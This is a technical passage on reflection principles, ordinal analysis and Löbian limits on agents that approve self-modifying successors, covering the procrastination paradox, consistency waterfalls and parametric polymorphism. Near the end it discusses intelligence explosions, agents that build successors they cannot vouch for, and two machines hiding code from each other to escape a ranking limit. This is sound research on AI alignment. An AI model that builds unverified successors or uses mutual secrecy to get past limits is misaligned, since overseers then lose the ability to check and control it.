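The same calculations can locate existing theories on a scale. *A Note on Iterated Consistency* (2017) states Schmerl's theorem, which relates reflection for sentences of different complexity. Over primitive recursive arithmetic, a theory much weaker than PA, α rounds of reflection for Π(n+1) sentences prove the same Πn sentences as ω^α rounds of reflection for Πn sentences. Each reduction in complexity therefore requires an exponential increase in the number of rounds.

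The theorem explains why PA's strength, measured by iterated consistency, is ε₀. PA is equivalent to the base theory together with one round of uniform reflection for sentences of every complexity. The part of that round that covers Π4 sentences proves the same Π3 sentences as ω rounds of Π3 reflection, the same Π2 sentences as ω^ω rounds of Π2 reflection, and the same Π1 sentences as ω^(ω^ω) rounds of Π1 reflection, which is just consistency. Starting from Π5 adds another ω to the tower of exponents, and the ordinals approach ε₀ as the starting level rises.

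Beklemishev and others have extended the method to stronger theories. *Reflection algebras and conservation results for theories of iterated truth* (2019) shows that induction up to φ_(α+1)(0) proves the consistency of a theory in which one can repeat arithmetical set-building ω^α times. For ω repetitions (α = 1), this ordinal is φ₂(0), which is also the limit of the climb from PA.

*A Reflection Calculus for Bar Induction and the Linearity of Consistency Strength* (Pakhomov and Lazar, October 2026) takes the method well past Γ₀. It studies the theories that a few reflection operators generate from ACA₀. Some operators add ordinary reflection, the principle that provable statements are true. Others add a semantic kind, which implies that every set belongs to a structure that has the standard natural numbers and satisfies the theory. Two semantic steps are enough to produce ATR₀, and the whole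 family combined gives Bar Induction. The theory at position α has ordinal ε_α, so the scale that measures the climb from PA continues up to the Bachmann-Howard ordinal.

They also proved that consistency strength linearly orders this whole large family, with no infinite descent. Walsh describes artificial theories outside such an ordering, which are incomparable or descend forever, and calls it a major unsolved problem to explain why neither happens among the theories mathematicians actually use. The semantic operators, however, are additional axioms that a designer would have to choose, and an agent climbing from PA by the autonomy rule never obtains them.

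### What the rule gives an agent

An agent that follows the rule never has to guess whether a notation is correct. The designers can see from outside that it never moves from a sound theory to an unsound one, but the agent can't prove this. Even when its theory proves that a higher level α is well-founded, Löb's theorem still prevents it from proving that the theory at α is sound. The agent moves up without such a proof because it is programmed to follow the rule.

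This causes trouble when the agent builds a successor. A parent at level ω can approve a child at level 3, as long as the child stays there. If the child also follows the rule, it can climb past its parent to any level below φ₂(0). To approve that child, the parent would need to know that everything the child might come to prove is true. That is reflection for U, which no agent in the climb has. So the parent can only approve children that cannot climb, or whose program keeps them below the parent's level. An agent therefore can't use the climb to replace the levels that its chain of successors uses up.

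Designers could give the first agent RFN(U) as an axiom. The agent could then approve a child that climbs freely below φ₂(0), but the child could not approve a grandchild with the same freedom. If the first agent also climbed from its new starting point, it would reach a higher ceiling and need another axiom to pass it.

The starting theory largely determines how far the climb can go. Strahm reports that the unfolding of finitist arithmetic, which allows only a restricted logic and a weaker form of induction, ends at primitive recursive arithmetic. With the bar rule added, it ends at PA, the theory the agents in the examples above started from.

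## The case that every chain of full trust must end

Every chain of approvals so far has ended because its levels ran out. Marcello Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong proved that no program can list an infinite sequence of sound theories in which each trusts the next, where trust means full reflection. This holds whether or not the sequence is built from ordinals. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote up the argument in *The Procrastination Paradox*, one of the workshop reports that MIRI announced in *7 new technical reports and a new paper* (2013).

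The theorem concerns an infinite sequence of theories T₀, T₁, T₂, … The subscripts now count generations, so the first agent uses T₀ and its successor uses T₁. Suppose a program lists the theories, each theory includes PA, and each proves uniform reflection for the next. Then every theory in the sequence proves something false about the ordinary natural numbers.

### A button that every agent leaves to the next

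In one thought experiment, each agent in an endless row has one chance to press a button. They all want some agent to press it and don't care which. Agent n reasons in Tₙ. If Tₙ proves that a later agent will press the button, agent n does nothing. Otherwise, it presses the button.

The following argument takes place inside Tₙ:

1. Agent n+1 either presses the button or does nothing.
2. If it presses the button, then an agent after agent n presses it.
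3. If it does nothing, then Tₙ₊₁ proves that some agent after agent n+1 will press the button. Reflection for Tₙ₊₁ implies that this is true, so again an agent after agent n presses the button.
4. In both cases, some agent after agent n presses the button.

So Tₙ proves that a later agent will press the button, and agent n does nothing. This holds for every n, so nobody ever presses the button, and each theory has proved a false sentence.

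In the earlier version of this example, a single agent trusted its own theory, which made the theory inconsistent. Here every agent has a different theory, and the theories can all be consistent. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had already constructed a sequence that meets the theorem's conditions, and Fallenstein (2013), in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, confirms that the theories in that sequence are consistent but unsound. Agents that used them would keep waiting and would never run into a contradiction that might reveal the mistake.

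A finite chain avoids the problem. Its last agent has no successor to leave the button to, so if its theory is sound, it presses the button, and any earlier agent that waited was right to do so. In the endless chain, every agent's reason for waiting depends on a later agent's reason.

The theorem does not depend on what the agents want, which answers the objection that no real agent has infinitely many chances to press a button, or that a sensible goal would include a deadline. Agents with a deadline would press the button in time, but the argument above also works with a different statement in place of "agent n presses the button". Gödel's diagonal construction gives a formula P(n) that PA proves equivalent to "Tₙ does not prove that P(k) holds for some k greater than n". If each theory proves reflection for the next, the theories prove false sentences about P.

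Replacing proof with probability doesn't automatically help either. Fallenstein and Soares report that the paradox arises in almost the same form in a system by Paul Christiano and colleagues that assigns probabilities to sentences.

### Consistency, 1-consistency and 2-consistency

Full reflection covers every sentence of arithmetic, but a weaker form might be enough for an agent. A theory is n-consistent if it is consistent with every true Πn sentence. Equivalently, all its Σn theorems are true, because if it proved a false Σn sentence, the negation of that sentence would be a true Πn sentence that contradicts the theory. Its Π(n+1) theorems are then also true. Such a theorem states that every number has some Σn property, and if a number lacked the property, the theory would prove a false Σn sentence about that number.

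An agent that has proved its successor's theory n-consistent can therefore rely on the successor's Σn and Π(n+1) conclusions. Whether the chain can continue forever depends on n:

| What each theory proves about the next | Example of a conclusion the agent can rely on | Can a program list an endless sequence of such theories? |
|---|---|---|
| It is consistent | "The AI never destroys the world" (Π1) | Yes, even if all the theories are sound |
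| It is 1-consistent | "Every request eventually gets an answer" (Π2) | Yes, with 1-consistent theories |
| It is 2-consistent | "From some time on, no request fails" (Σ2) | No, if the theories are 2-consistent |

*Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* (Łełyk and Walsh, 2025) recounts how Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay answered a question by Haim Gaifman. They showed that a program can list an endless sequence of sound theories, each including PA and proving the next one consistent. However, PA cannot prove that every theory in the sequence includes PA and proves the next one consistent. Fallenstein mentions that an argument like Löb's shows why. Suppose PA did prove that claim, and let θ be the sentence "every theory in the sequence is inconsistent".

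1. Work in PA, and assume that PA proves θ.
2. Every theory in the sequence includes PA, so it also proves θ. In particular, it proves that the next theory is inconsistent.
3. It also proves that the next theory is consistent, so it is itself inconsistent. This applies to every theory in the sequence, which establishes θ.
4. PA therefore proves "if PA proves θ, then θ". By Löb's theorem, PA proves θ.

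Since T₀ includes PA, it proves both that T₁ is consistent and that T₁ is inconsistent. So no sequence of consistent theories can have this property. The same argument applies to any stronger theory that all the agents share. A designer who uses only the theory the agents share may be able to check the first link, or the thousandth, but can't prove that every link holds.

Pakhomov and Walsh proved that an endless sequence exists for 1-consistency. In the original button story, whether an agent presses depends on whether a proof exists, and no program can settle that in every case. Suppose instead that agent n spends a set number of steps searching for a proof that it can wait, and presses the button if it hasn't found one. A program can now check whether an agent pressed the button, so "some later agent presses the button" is a Σ1 sentence. Each theory still proves this sentence by the earlier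 argument, and because the theory is 1-consistent, the sentence is true. The agents who press do so because they run out of steps before finding the proof that they could have waited.

With unlimited searches, "agent n presses the button" means that no proof exists in Tₙ, which is a Π1 statement. "Some later agent presses the button" puts "some" in front of a Π1 condition, so it is Σ2. The original argument therefore needs each theory to prove only that the next one is 2-consistent, meaning that its Σ2 theorems are true, rather than full reflection. The argument shows that every theory in the sequence proves a false Σ2 sentence. So no program can list an endless sequence of 2-consistent theories in which each proves the next one 2-consistent.

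Pakhomov and Walsh published this result in *Reflection ranks and ordinal analysis* with a proof that relies on Gödel's second theorem. Let B be a weak theory that every theory in the sequence includes. Let D be the sentence "a program lists an endless sequence of theories that include B, the first is 2-consistent, and each proves the next one 2-consistent". Now work in B with D as an extra axiom:

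1. By D, some such sequence exists. Its first theory, T₀, is consistent with every true Π2 sentence.
2. From T₁ onwards, every theory includes B and proves the next one 2-consistent. This is a true Π2 sentence, because it states that for every place in the sequence there are proofs of a certain kind. T₀ is therefore consistent with it.
3. T₀ also proves that T₁ is 2-consistent. Together with the sentence in step 2, this implies D, since the sequence that starts at T₁ is of the required kind. So T₀ is consistent with D.
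4. Since T₀ includes B, the theory B + D is consistent.

B + D proves its own consistency, so it is inconsistent by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. B therefore proves that D is false. The argument fails for 1-consistency at step 2, because a 1-consistent theory need not be consistent with every true Π2 sentence.

The difference between 1-consistency and 2-consistency matters for choosing goals. An endless chain can preserve trust in a promise to answer every request, but the theorem rules out an endless chain that preserves trust in every claim that a system will eventually settle permanently. A designer might want that kind of guarantee for a system that keeps modifying itself.

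### Sequences that no program can list

If the agents and their surroundings are computable, a program can list the whole chain of theories by simulating them. The theorem might not apply to a chain whose successors depend on something no program can predict. The logicians Montalbán and Shavrukov separately asked whether a machine with answers to the halting problem could compute an endless chain of 2-consistent theories. Walsh still listed the question as open in 2021.

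Łełyk and Walsh found that the answer depends on how a formula describes the sequence. Each theory still has axioms that some program can list, but the formula can specify the theories in two ways:

- **By axioms.** The formula states which sentences are axioms of the nth theory.
- **By programs.** The formula states which program lists the axioms of the nth theory.

For 2-consistency, a Π1 formula can describe an endless sequence by its axioms, but no Σ2 formula can describe one by its programs, even though every Π1 formula also counts as Σ2. A machine that can solve the halting problem can decide every Π1 question, so the answer to Montalbán and Shavrukov's question is positive for axioms. The answer is negative for programs, because any sequence of programs that such a machine computes has a Σ2 definition.

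The reason is that Łełyk and Walsh give the nth theory in their sequences a special axiom about the next theory only if a certain condition holds. A description by axioms can leave the axiom out when the condition fails, but a description by programs must name one program if the condition holds and another if it fails. Its formula therefore has to express both the condition and its negation, which makes it more complex.

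Programs also allow two kinds of trust. A theory may prove "whatever program comes next in the sequence, its theory is 2-consistent", relying on the formula that defines the sequence. Or it may prove the 2-consistency of the particular program that does come next. The results for 2-consistency are as follows:

| What the formula gives, and what each theory proves | Definition that allows an endless sequence | Definition that is too simple |
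|---|---|---|
| The axioms of each theory; the next set of axioms is 2-consistent | Π1 | Σ1 |
| A program for each theory; whatever program comes next is 2-consistent | Π2 | Σ2 |
| A program for each theory; this particular next program is 2-consistent | None given | Σ2 |

All of these results require each theory to prove that the next place in the sequence is not empty. In the last row, Łełyk and Walsh give endless sequences only for consistency and 1-consistency, but that row comes closest to a parent reading the source code of a successor it has written. The encouraging result in the first row doesn't help such a parent, because it concerns a description that need not identify the successor's program.

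The same pattern holds for larger m. Endless sequences of m-consistent theories can have Π(m−1) descriptions by axioms and Πm descriptions by programs, but not Σ(m−1) descriptions by axioms or Σm descriptions by programs. Greater trust therefore requires a more complex sequence. Full reflection includes m-consistency for every m, but each formula of arithmetic has a fixed complexity. So no arithmetical formula can describe an endless sequence of sound theories in which each proves full reflection for the next. This extends the button theorem from sequences that a program can list to all sequences that an arithmetical formula can describe.

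### Knowing a larger ordinal than one's successor

Alexander reached a similar conclusion by considering what agents know about ordinals. His idealised agents know only truths, know everything that follows logically from what they know, and have knowledge that a program can list. They can know facts about programs, which notations are correct, and what other agents know. One agent "totally endorses" another if it knows that everything the other knows is true and also knows programs that list the other's knowledge.

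Alexander ranks an agent by the smallest ordinal greater than every ordinal for which the agent recognises a notation. In his notation system, a program that prints only correct notations is itself a correct notation for the smallest ordinal greater than all the ordinals they denote. Suppose agent A totally endorses agent B.

1. A knows a program that prints exactly the notations that B recognises as correct.
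2. Since A knows that B is truthful, it knows that every notation this program prints is correct.
3. A therefore knows that the program is itself a correct notation.
4. The program names an ordinal greater than every ordinal for which B recognises a notation, so A ranks above B.

For example, if B recognises notations for exactly the ordinals below ε₀, A's program names ε₀. An endless sequence of agents, each totally endorsing the next, would give an infinite descending sequence of ordinals, which is impossible. An agent also can't totally endorse itself, because it would have to rank above itself. William Reinhardt had already proved that a machine of this kind can't know both its own code and its own truthfulness.

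For the proof to work, the agents must know the rule that step 3 relies on, but they don't need to understand ordinals. The proof also doesn't use Gödel's diagonal construction, which Alexander emphasises by leaving the symbols for addition and multiplication out of his formal language. The converse of the theorem is false, because an agent can rank above another without knowing the other's code or knowing that the other is truthful.

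There are endless sequences of theories in which each proves the next consistent or 1-consistent, but Alexander (2020) explains in *AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law* that these constructions work only for weaker languages than the one his agents use. His agents can ask whether a notation is correct, which is a Π¹₁ question and generally harder than any question in arithmetic. To endorse another agent, they must also trust its answers to these questions.

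### The same descent for theories of sets

In *An incompleteness theorem via ordinal analysis*, Walsh (2021) makes a similar argument about ordinary theories, without agents or knowledge. A theory is Π¹₁-sound if all its Π¹₁ theorems are true, including every theorem stating that some ordering is well-founded. Walsh considers theories that include ACA₀ and a principle for choosing infinitely many sets at once. He proves that there is no infinite sequence of such theories in which each theory is Π¹₁-sound and proves that the next one is too.

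Walsh assigns each theory T the smallest ordinal greater than the length of every ordering T proves well-founded, so T doesn't prove any ordering of that length well-founded. He then constructs an ordering of that length. He starts with any computable ordering of the same length and keeps a position only if the part of the ordering up to it fits inside an ordering that T proves well-founded. If the result had an infinite descent, so would one of the orderings that T proves well-founded, and T would have proved a false Π¹₁ sentence. So if T is Π¹₁-sound, the new ordering is well-founded, and a theory of sets can prove this implication.

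So T doesn't prove its own Π¹₁-soundness. If a parent's theory proves that its child's theory is Π¹₁-sound, it also proves that an ordering whose length is the child's ordinal is well-founded, so the parent's ordinal is larger than the child's. An endless chain would again give an infinite descending sequence of ordinals.

Both proofs turn trust in a successor into knowledge of an ordinal that the successor doesn't reach. Alexander's is shorter because his notation system already supplies most of what the proof needs, whereas Walsh has to build a suitable ordering. But Walsh doesn't need to assume that the theories prove every logical consequence of one another's truthfulness in a language about knowledge, so his theorem is more direct evidence about agents that act on proofs. It also covers some theories whose axioms no program can list, while Alexander's agents must be mechanical.

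Pakhomov and Walsh had earlier proved a version for all theories that include ACA₀ and have axioms a program can list. *Reflection ranks via infinitary derivations* (2021) gives a short proof similar to the one for 2-consistency. A Π¹₁-sound theory is consistent with every true Σ¹₁ sentence, and "some set codes an endless sequence of this kind" is Σ¹₁. A set can code any sequence of theories, however hard the sequence is to define. So for Π¹₁-soundness, the chain must end even in an unpredictable world, and the distinction between axioms and programs no longer matters.

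### The argument against an intelligence explosion

In an intelligence explosion, a machine designs a more intelligent machine, which designs an even more intelligent one, and so on. Alexander presents his theorem as evidence against this possibility. A machine that designs another without help presumably knows its code. If the goal is high intelligence, the designer should also make sure the new machine believes no mathematical falsehoods. Alexander concludes that the designer totally endorses its creation and therefore ranks above it.

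The argument holds even if the new machine is too complex for its designer to simulate, because the designer only has to write the program in step 1, which it can do by pasting the new machine's code into another program without running either. It also holds if the designer chooses at random from a finite list of designs, because the designer can know that the result is truthful only if it knows that every design on the list is. It covers self-modification too, with the modified agent in the role of the child. The conclusion that no chain of total endorsements is endless doesn't depend on whether naming ordinals measures intelligence.

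The argument's weak step is from making a truthful machine to knowing that it is truthful. An agent that reasons in PA can write the program of a successor that uses PA with induction up to ε₀. This successor's theorems are true, and it can prove that a certain ordering is well-founded, which its parent can't. But the parent can't prove that the successor's theorems are true. The theorem therefore limits only designers that insist on knowing this. A designer willing to risk error could build a more capable successor, and that successor could do the same, with a new risk each time. This result is uncomfortable for safety because the limit doesn't apply to reckless agents.

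Learning also weakens the conclusion. A machine might discover new mathematics, or be told of it, after its designer has finished. Alexander replies that the machine has made only finitely many observations at any time, so one could tell the designer about all of them before comparing the two. But that compares the machine with a better-informed designer, and leaves open whether it has surpassed the designer as the designer was when it built the machine. The reply also requires the designer to know that the machine remains truthful after those observations, even though someone may have told it something false.

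Alexander's ranking also leaves out much of what people mean by intelligence. In the later paper, Alexander accepts that a child may be faster and better than its parent at solving practical problems, perhaps for many generations, while its knowledge of ordinals shrinks. An explosion in engineering ability could finish well before the descending sequence of ordinals ended.

### Two parents and a secret

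Alexander allows one exception. Suppose two machines, X and Y, build a child together, each writing part of the code and hiding it from the other. If X and Y trust each other, both may know that the child is truthful, but neither knows its whole program. X can still conclude that some program prints all the notations the child recognises, and that they are all correct. But X can't write that program down, so X has no notation for the larger ordinal. The child may therefore rank above both parents.

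A related result makes this use of ignorance more plausible. *Self-referential theories* (2020) reports that Timothy Carlson proved Reinhardt's conjecture that a truthful machine can know that it is truthful and that it has some code, as long as it doesn't know which code. So hiding a machine's program from it removes an obstacle even to its trust in itself.

Alexander compares this exception with the Knight-Darwin law in biology, which states that no line of organisms can continue forever with only one parent in each generation. In an endless line of truthful machines whose creators know them to be truthful, some must have more than one creator. Such collaborations must recur, because a line with only single creators after some point would have to end.

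This exception requires collaborators with separate origins, or information that no common ancestor could have predicted. If a single machine built both X and Y and could work out the child's code and truthfulness from theirs, the child would rank below that machine. Two copies of one system, or two systems that one laboratory's AI designed, may therefore gain nothing by keeping secrets from each other. The secrecy also has to last, because if X later reads the child's whole program and still knows that the child is truthful, X can name the larger ordinal and ranks above the child again.

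The greater difficulty for an agent that acts on proofs is justifying its trust. A parent in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's model bases its approval on the successor's source code, so it can't approve code it hasn't seen. Alexander assumes that the collaborators trust each other but doesn't explain how either could establish that the other's hidden contribution is safe.

Alexander suggests that people worried about losing control of advanced AI might limit its variety, in the extreme by building only one system, which would have no partner. That would limit how far the system could reproduce while vouching for its offspring, but it wouldn't stop a system willing to build offspring it couldn't vouch for.

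## The case for endless chains with weaker trust

An agent whose goal is that some harm never happens needs only its successor's conclusions about that harm to be true. For Π1 conclusions, the consistency of the successor's theory is enough to guarantee this. The theorem against endless chains of full trust does not cover this weaker trust. At MIRI's December 2013 workshop, Paul Christiano and Benja Fallenstein constructed an endless chain of this kind by weakening an earlier sequence of theories that had achieved full trust but proved falsehoods.

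### Why the simplest waterfall fails

The most direct way to define an endless chain is to let S₀ be PA plus reflection for S₁, S₁ be PA plus reflection for S₂, and so on. This is the simplest form of what Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called a waterfall. The definition is circular, because each theory depends on the next and none can be defined first. Gödel's diagonal construction still lets us write it down by defining all the theories at once.

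One might expect many sequences to fit such a definition, some of them consistent. Stiennon (2013), in *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined*, presents a theorem of Will Sawin and Fallenstein that rules this out. PA proves that any two sequences fitting the definition have the same theorems at every place. The proof uses Löb's theorem:

1. Let θ be the sentence "the two sequences have the same theorems at every place". Work in PA, and assume that PA proves θ.
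2. Every theory in both sequences includes PA, so each of them proves θ.
3. The nth theory of the first sequence has reflection axioms for the next theory of that sequence. Because it proves θ, it also proves the corresponding axioms for the second sequence, and the same holds the other way round. The two nth theories therefore have the same theorems.
4. This establishes θ, so PA proves "if PA proves θ, then θ". By Löb's theorem, PA proves θ.

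A sequence in which every theory is inconsistent fits the definition, because if S₁ proves everything, reflection for S₁ makes everything a theorem of S₀. All sequences that fit have the same theorems, so no consistent sequence fits.

Stiennon also derives Löb's theorem from this result. Suppose T has the axiom "if T proves φ, then φ". Then T and T + φ both fit the definition of T, so they have the same theorems, and T proves φ.

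### The soundness waterfall

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff avoided the collapse by attaching a condition to each reflection axiom. Let ψ(n) be the statement "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in ZFC". In the soundness waterfall, Sₙ is PA together with these axioms:

ψ(n) → RFN(Sₙ₊₁)

If ZFC is consistent, ψ(n) is true for every n, and PA can prove each case by a finite check. S₅ therefore proves ψ(5), and so proves full reflection for S₆. But PA can't prove that ψ(n) holds for every n, because that would prove ZFC consistent. So PA can't show that the reflection axioms apply at every place in the sequence, and the inconsistent sequence no longer fits the definition.

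Albert Visser had found a similar sequence 25 years earlier. In the version that Łełyk and Walsh present, the nth theory has reflection for the next one if no number up to n codes a contradiction in ZF, which is ZFC without the axiom of choice. Their proof that the theories are consistent also works for the soundness waterfall:

1. Work in ZFC, and suppose that ZFC is inconsistent. Let n be the smallest number that codes a contradiction. PA can check this number, so the condition on Sₙ's axioms fails and Sₙ is equivalent to PA.
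2. Sₙ₋₁ is then equivalent to PA with one round of uniform reflection, Sₙ₋₂ to PA with two rounds, and S₀ to PA with n rounds. ZFC proves that all these theories are consistent.
3. ZFC therefore proves "if ZFC is inconsistent, S₀ is consistent". Turned around, this is "if S₀ is inconsistent, ZFC is consistent".
4. If S₀ really were inconsistent, ZFC could check the contradiction and conclude that ZFC is consistent. By Gödel's second theorem, ZFC would then be inconsistent. So if ZFC is consistent, S₀ is too.

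The later theories are also consistent. S₀ proves that S₁ is consistent. If S₁ were inconsistent, S₀ would prove that too, and so would be inconsistent itself. The same argument then shows that S₂ is consistent, and so on.

If ZFC had a contradiction, the waterfall would be an ordinary finite countdown from an unknown number. If ZFC is consistent, the countdown never ends, but no theory in the waterfall can prove that it never ends.

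In fact, every theory in the waterfall proves the opposite. Let θ now be "every theory in the waterfall proves that ZFC is inconsistent".

1. Work in PA, and assume that PA proves θ. Sₙ includes PA, so it proves that Sₙ₊₁ proves that ZFC is inconsistent.
2. Now reason in Sₙ, and suppose that ZFC is consistent. Then ψ(n) holds, so reflection for Sₙ₊₁ applies. It follows that ZFC is inconsistent, which contradicts the supposition.
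3. Sₙ therefore proves that ZFC is inconsistent. This works for every n, which establishes θ, and by Löb's theorem PA proves θ.

The previous section's theorem implies that these theories prove something false, and one example is "Some number codes a contradiction in ZFC." This sentence is Σ1, so the theories are not even 1-consistent, as Łełyk and Walsh note of Visser's. An agent using S₀ would wrongly conclude that the chain eventually reaches a generation whose theory is just PA, with no trust in its own successor.

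Visser (1988), in *A descending hierarchy of reflection principles*, contrasts descending sequences like this with Feferman's ascending ones, which start from a theory that someone already accepts and continue by reflecting on it. A descending sequence, Visser writes, rests "on presumption", because each theory asserts reflection for the next and none supplies a starting point. He calls the theories "thoroughly ungrounded" and studied them for that reason.

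Truth predicates behave similarly. Tarski's theorem prevents a language from defining its own truth, but a language can have an endless series of truth predicates, each covering sentences that use only earlier ones. *Waterfall Truth Predicates* reverses the order, so that each predicate covers sentences that use only later ones, and attaches the condition ψ(n) again. The resulting theory is unsound because of Yablo's paradox, which concerns an endless list of sentences, each stating that all the later ones are false. Suppose the first sentence is true. Then all the later ones are false, including the second. But the second states that all the sentences after it are false, and they are, so it is also true. So the first sentence must be false, and the theory proves the same of every sentence on the list, yet if they are all false, each of them is true.

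### The consistency waterfall

Christiano and Fallenstein kept the condition and asked for less trust. In the consistency waterfall, as Fallenstein defines it, Tₙ is PA together with a single axiom:

ψ(n) → Con(Tₙ₊₁)

The extra axiom of T₇, for example, is "if 7 does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in ZFC, then T₈ is consistent". PA proves that 7 codes no such proof, so T₇ proves that T₈ is consistent. If ZFC is consistent, then for every n, Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent.

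The earlier argument for consistency also works with consistency statements in place of reflection. Suppose the smallest code of a contradiction in ZFC were 3. Then T₃ would be equivalent to PA, T₂ to PA + Con(PA), T₁ to PA + Con(PA + Con(PA)), and T₀ to PA + Con(T₁). ZFC proves that all such theories are consistent, and the rest of the argument is unchanged.

This time the theories are also sound. Tₙ adds only one axiom to PA, which states that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent if n passes the check, and Tₙ₊₁ is consistent. The false theorem about ZFC does not reappear, because deriving it required each theory to accept a Σ1 conclusion of the next, and a theory's consistency guarantees the truth of only its Π1 conclusions.

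The construction also works without set theory. Fallenstein remarks that ψ(n) can instead be "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in T₀", which refers to the waterfall itself. PA then proves that if T₀ is inconsistent, it is equivalent to one of PA, PA + Con(PA), PA + Con(PA + Con(PA)) and so on. Anyone who believes that all of these theories are consistent therefore has reason to believe that T₀ is too.

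PA can't prove the general statement "for every n, Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent". The natural proof would need ψ(n) for every n, and the previous section's argument from Löb's theorem excludes any other proof. T₀ is stronger than PA, but it can't prove the general statement either:

1. Suppose T₀ did prove it. If some n failed the check, Tₙ would be equivalent to PA, and PA would have to prove that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent. Since Tₙ₊₁ includes PA, PA would then prove its own consistency and be inconsistent.
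2. T₀ proves that PA is consistent, so it could conclude that no n fails the check, which means that ZFC is consistent.
3. ZFC proves that T₀ is consistent. If ZFC is inconsistent, T₀ is a finite level, and if ZFC is consistent, Gödel's second theorem gives the result. ZFC can carry out both halves of this argument.
4. A consistent ZFC proves only true Π1 sentences, so from the consistency of ZFC, T₀ could infer its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem, T₀ would be inconsistent.

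An outsider who assumes that ZFC is consistent can prove in a few lines that every link holds. The first agent can verify any single link by calculation, such as the one between generations 1,000 and 1,001, but it has no proof that the links continue forever.

### Goals that consistency can protect

Suppose an agent using Tₙ wants to build a successor that uses Tₙ₊₁. It needs to show that, for every action b, if Tₙ₊₁ proves the statement "if the successor does b, the goal is met", the statement is true. If the goal is Π1 and a finite calculation can determine whether the successor does b, this statement is also Π1. The agent then only needs to prove that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, and it can approve the successor without knowing which action it will choose.

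The statement "the world is never destroyed" qualifies if the world is computable and only a bounded amount of computation can happen before any given time. If Tₙ₊₁ proved that an action was safe when it would in fact destroy the world, Tₙ₊₁ could also verify the destruction by calculation. It would then be inconsistent, which Tₙ has ruled out.

No finite calculation can refute the claim that some later agent will press the button, so a consistent theory can prove that claim even if no agent ever presses it. Tₙ₊₁ is in fact sound, so it never proves such a falsehood, but Tₙ proves only that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent. An agent using Tₙ therefore can't use its successor's proofs to justify leaving the button to that successor, and it presses the button itself if pressing is its fallback action.

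Goals that involve degrees of success can still be Π1. Fallenstein and Soares consider an agent that receives a utility between 0 and 1 at each time step, with later steps counting for less, and compares an action with its fallback by their total weighted utility. Both totals are infinite sums, which a program does not seem able to compare directly, so they replace the comparison with an equivalent claim about finite sums. Stopping the action's sum at some step and adding the most it could still earn gives an upper bound on the action's total. Stopping the fallback's sum at some step gives a lower bound on the fallback's total. The action is at least as good as the fallback exactly when this upper bound is never below this lower bound, wherever the sums stop.

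If all the quantities are computable fractions, each comparison is ordinary arithmetic, so the claim is Π1. For example, suppose the weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. After eight steps, the remaining weights add up to 1/256. If the action is worse than the fallback by 1/100, comparing the first eight steps is enough to show it, because the remaining parts of the two sums can differ by at most 2/256.

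Discounting also changes the button problem. Suppose the agent earns 1 at every step from the press onwards, and its fallback is to press now. Waiting one step loses half of the total, so the agent can't prove that waiting is at least as good as pressing now.

Łełyk and Walsh's construction extends the same device to 1-consistency, which covers Π2 goals such as "every request eventually gets an answer". It needs a more demanding condition than ψ(n). The nth theory asserts that the next one is 1-consistent, provided that no proof coded by a number up to n in a certain stronger theory leads to a false Σ1 sentence. The stronger theory asserts every finite number of rounds of 1-consistency for the starting theory. If the condition failed somewhere, the chain would again be a finite countdown. If the stronger theory is 1-consistent, the condition always holds, and each theory in the chain can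 prove its own case because a true Σ1 sentence has an example that a program can check. The device can't be extended to 2-consistency for a sequence that a program lists, because the previous section's theorem rules this out.

### Why the ordinals stop falling

In Turing's and Feferman's progressions, each successor uses a smaller ordinal than its parent, so the chain ends. The theories in the consistency waterfall also get weaker at each step, since Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent and Tₙ₊₁ does not prove this itself. But their ordinals can fall only finitely many times.

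Fallenstein's argument starts from the fact that Tₙ includes Tₙ₊₁. The extra axiom of Tₙ₊₁ is "if n+1 passes the check, Tₙ₊₂ is consistent". This is a Π1 sentence, and Tₙ proves that every Π1 theorem of Tₙ₊₁ is true, so Tₙ proves the axiom. Any sensible way of assigning ordinals to theories gives a theory an ordinal at least as large as that of any theory it includes, so the ordinals of T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on never rise. Ordinals can't fall infinitely often, so from some generation onwards they stay the same. Fallenstein conjectured that they all equal the ordinal of PA, but had not had time to check.

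In the waterfall, a parent can prove its successor consistent even though the two have the same ordinal. In the section on autonomous progressions, one more round of reflection always meant a larger ordinal because each theory was a level of a progression along a well-ordering. The waterfall's theories are not levels of such a progression, and Tₙ₊₁'s special axiom lets it prove the consistency of Tₙ₊₂ without referring to any level.

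The agents' loss of mathematical strength therefore never becomes serious. Every theory in the chain includes all of PA. None of them proves Goodstein's theorem, because adding true Π1 sentences to PA is not enough to prove it, but a designer can replace PA with PA + RFN(PA) throughout. Every agent in the endless chain can then prove the theorem, whereas a countdown that preserves it has to stop.

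Although T₀ includes every later theory, there is a reason to use T₁: an agent using T₀ can approve a successor that uses T₁, but not one that uses T₀. A rule of always preferring the stronger theory would exclude every theory, since T₀ + Con(T₀) is stronger than T₀ in turn.

### Parametric polymorphism

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's other construction, which they called parametric polymorphism, lets every agent in the chain use the same theory, T_κ. This theory adds to PA a symbol κ, which stands for a natural number that no axiom fixes. T_κ also has a weakened reflection principle for itself: if κ is greater than 0 and T_κ proves φ, then φ holds with κ−1 in place of κ.

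A theory with reflection for itself would normally be inconsistent, but replacing κ with κ−1 prevents this. If κ is 0, the new axioms are true because their condition is not met. Suppose that all the axioms are true when κ is 5. Everything that T_κ proves is then true when κ is 5, so it is true with κ−1 in place of κ when κ is 6. The axioms are therefore also true when κ is 6. By induction, they are true for every natural number κ, so T_κ proves no upper limit on κ.

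To use the theory, an agent adopts the goal that the world stays safe for κ steps, and acts only after proving that its action achieves this. It can approve a successor that follows the same rule:

1. If κ is 0, the parent has nothing to prove.
2. If κ is greater than 0, the successor acts only after T_κ proves that its action keeps the world safe for κ steps.
3. By the reflection principle, the successor's action really does keep the world safe for κ−1 steps.
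4. The parent's own step comes first, so the total is κ steps, which is what the parent needs.

The successor can approve its own successor in the same way, and the agents lose nothing from one generation to the next. Because T_κ is true whatever number κ stands for, an action that it proves safe for κ steps is safe for any number of steps, so the designers can conclude that the action is safe forever.

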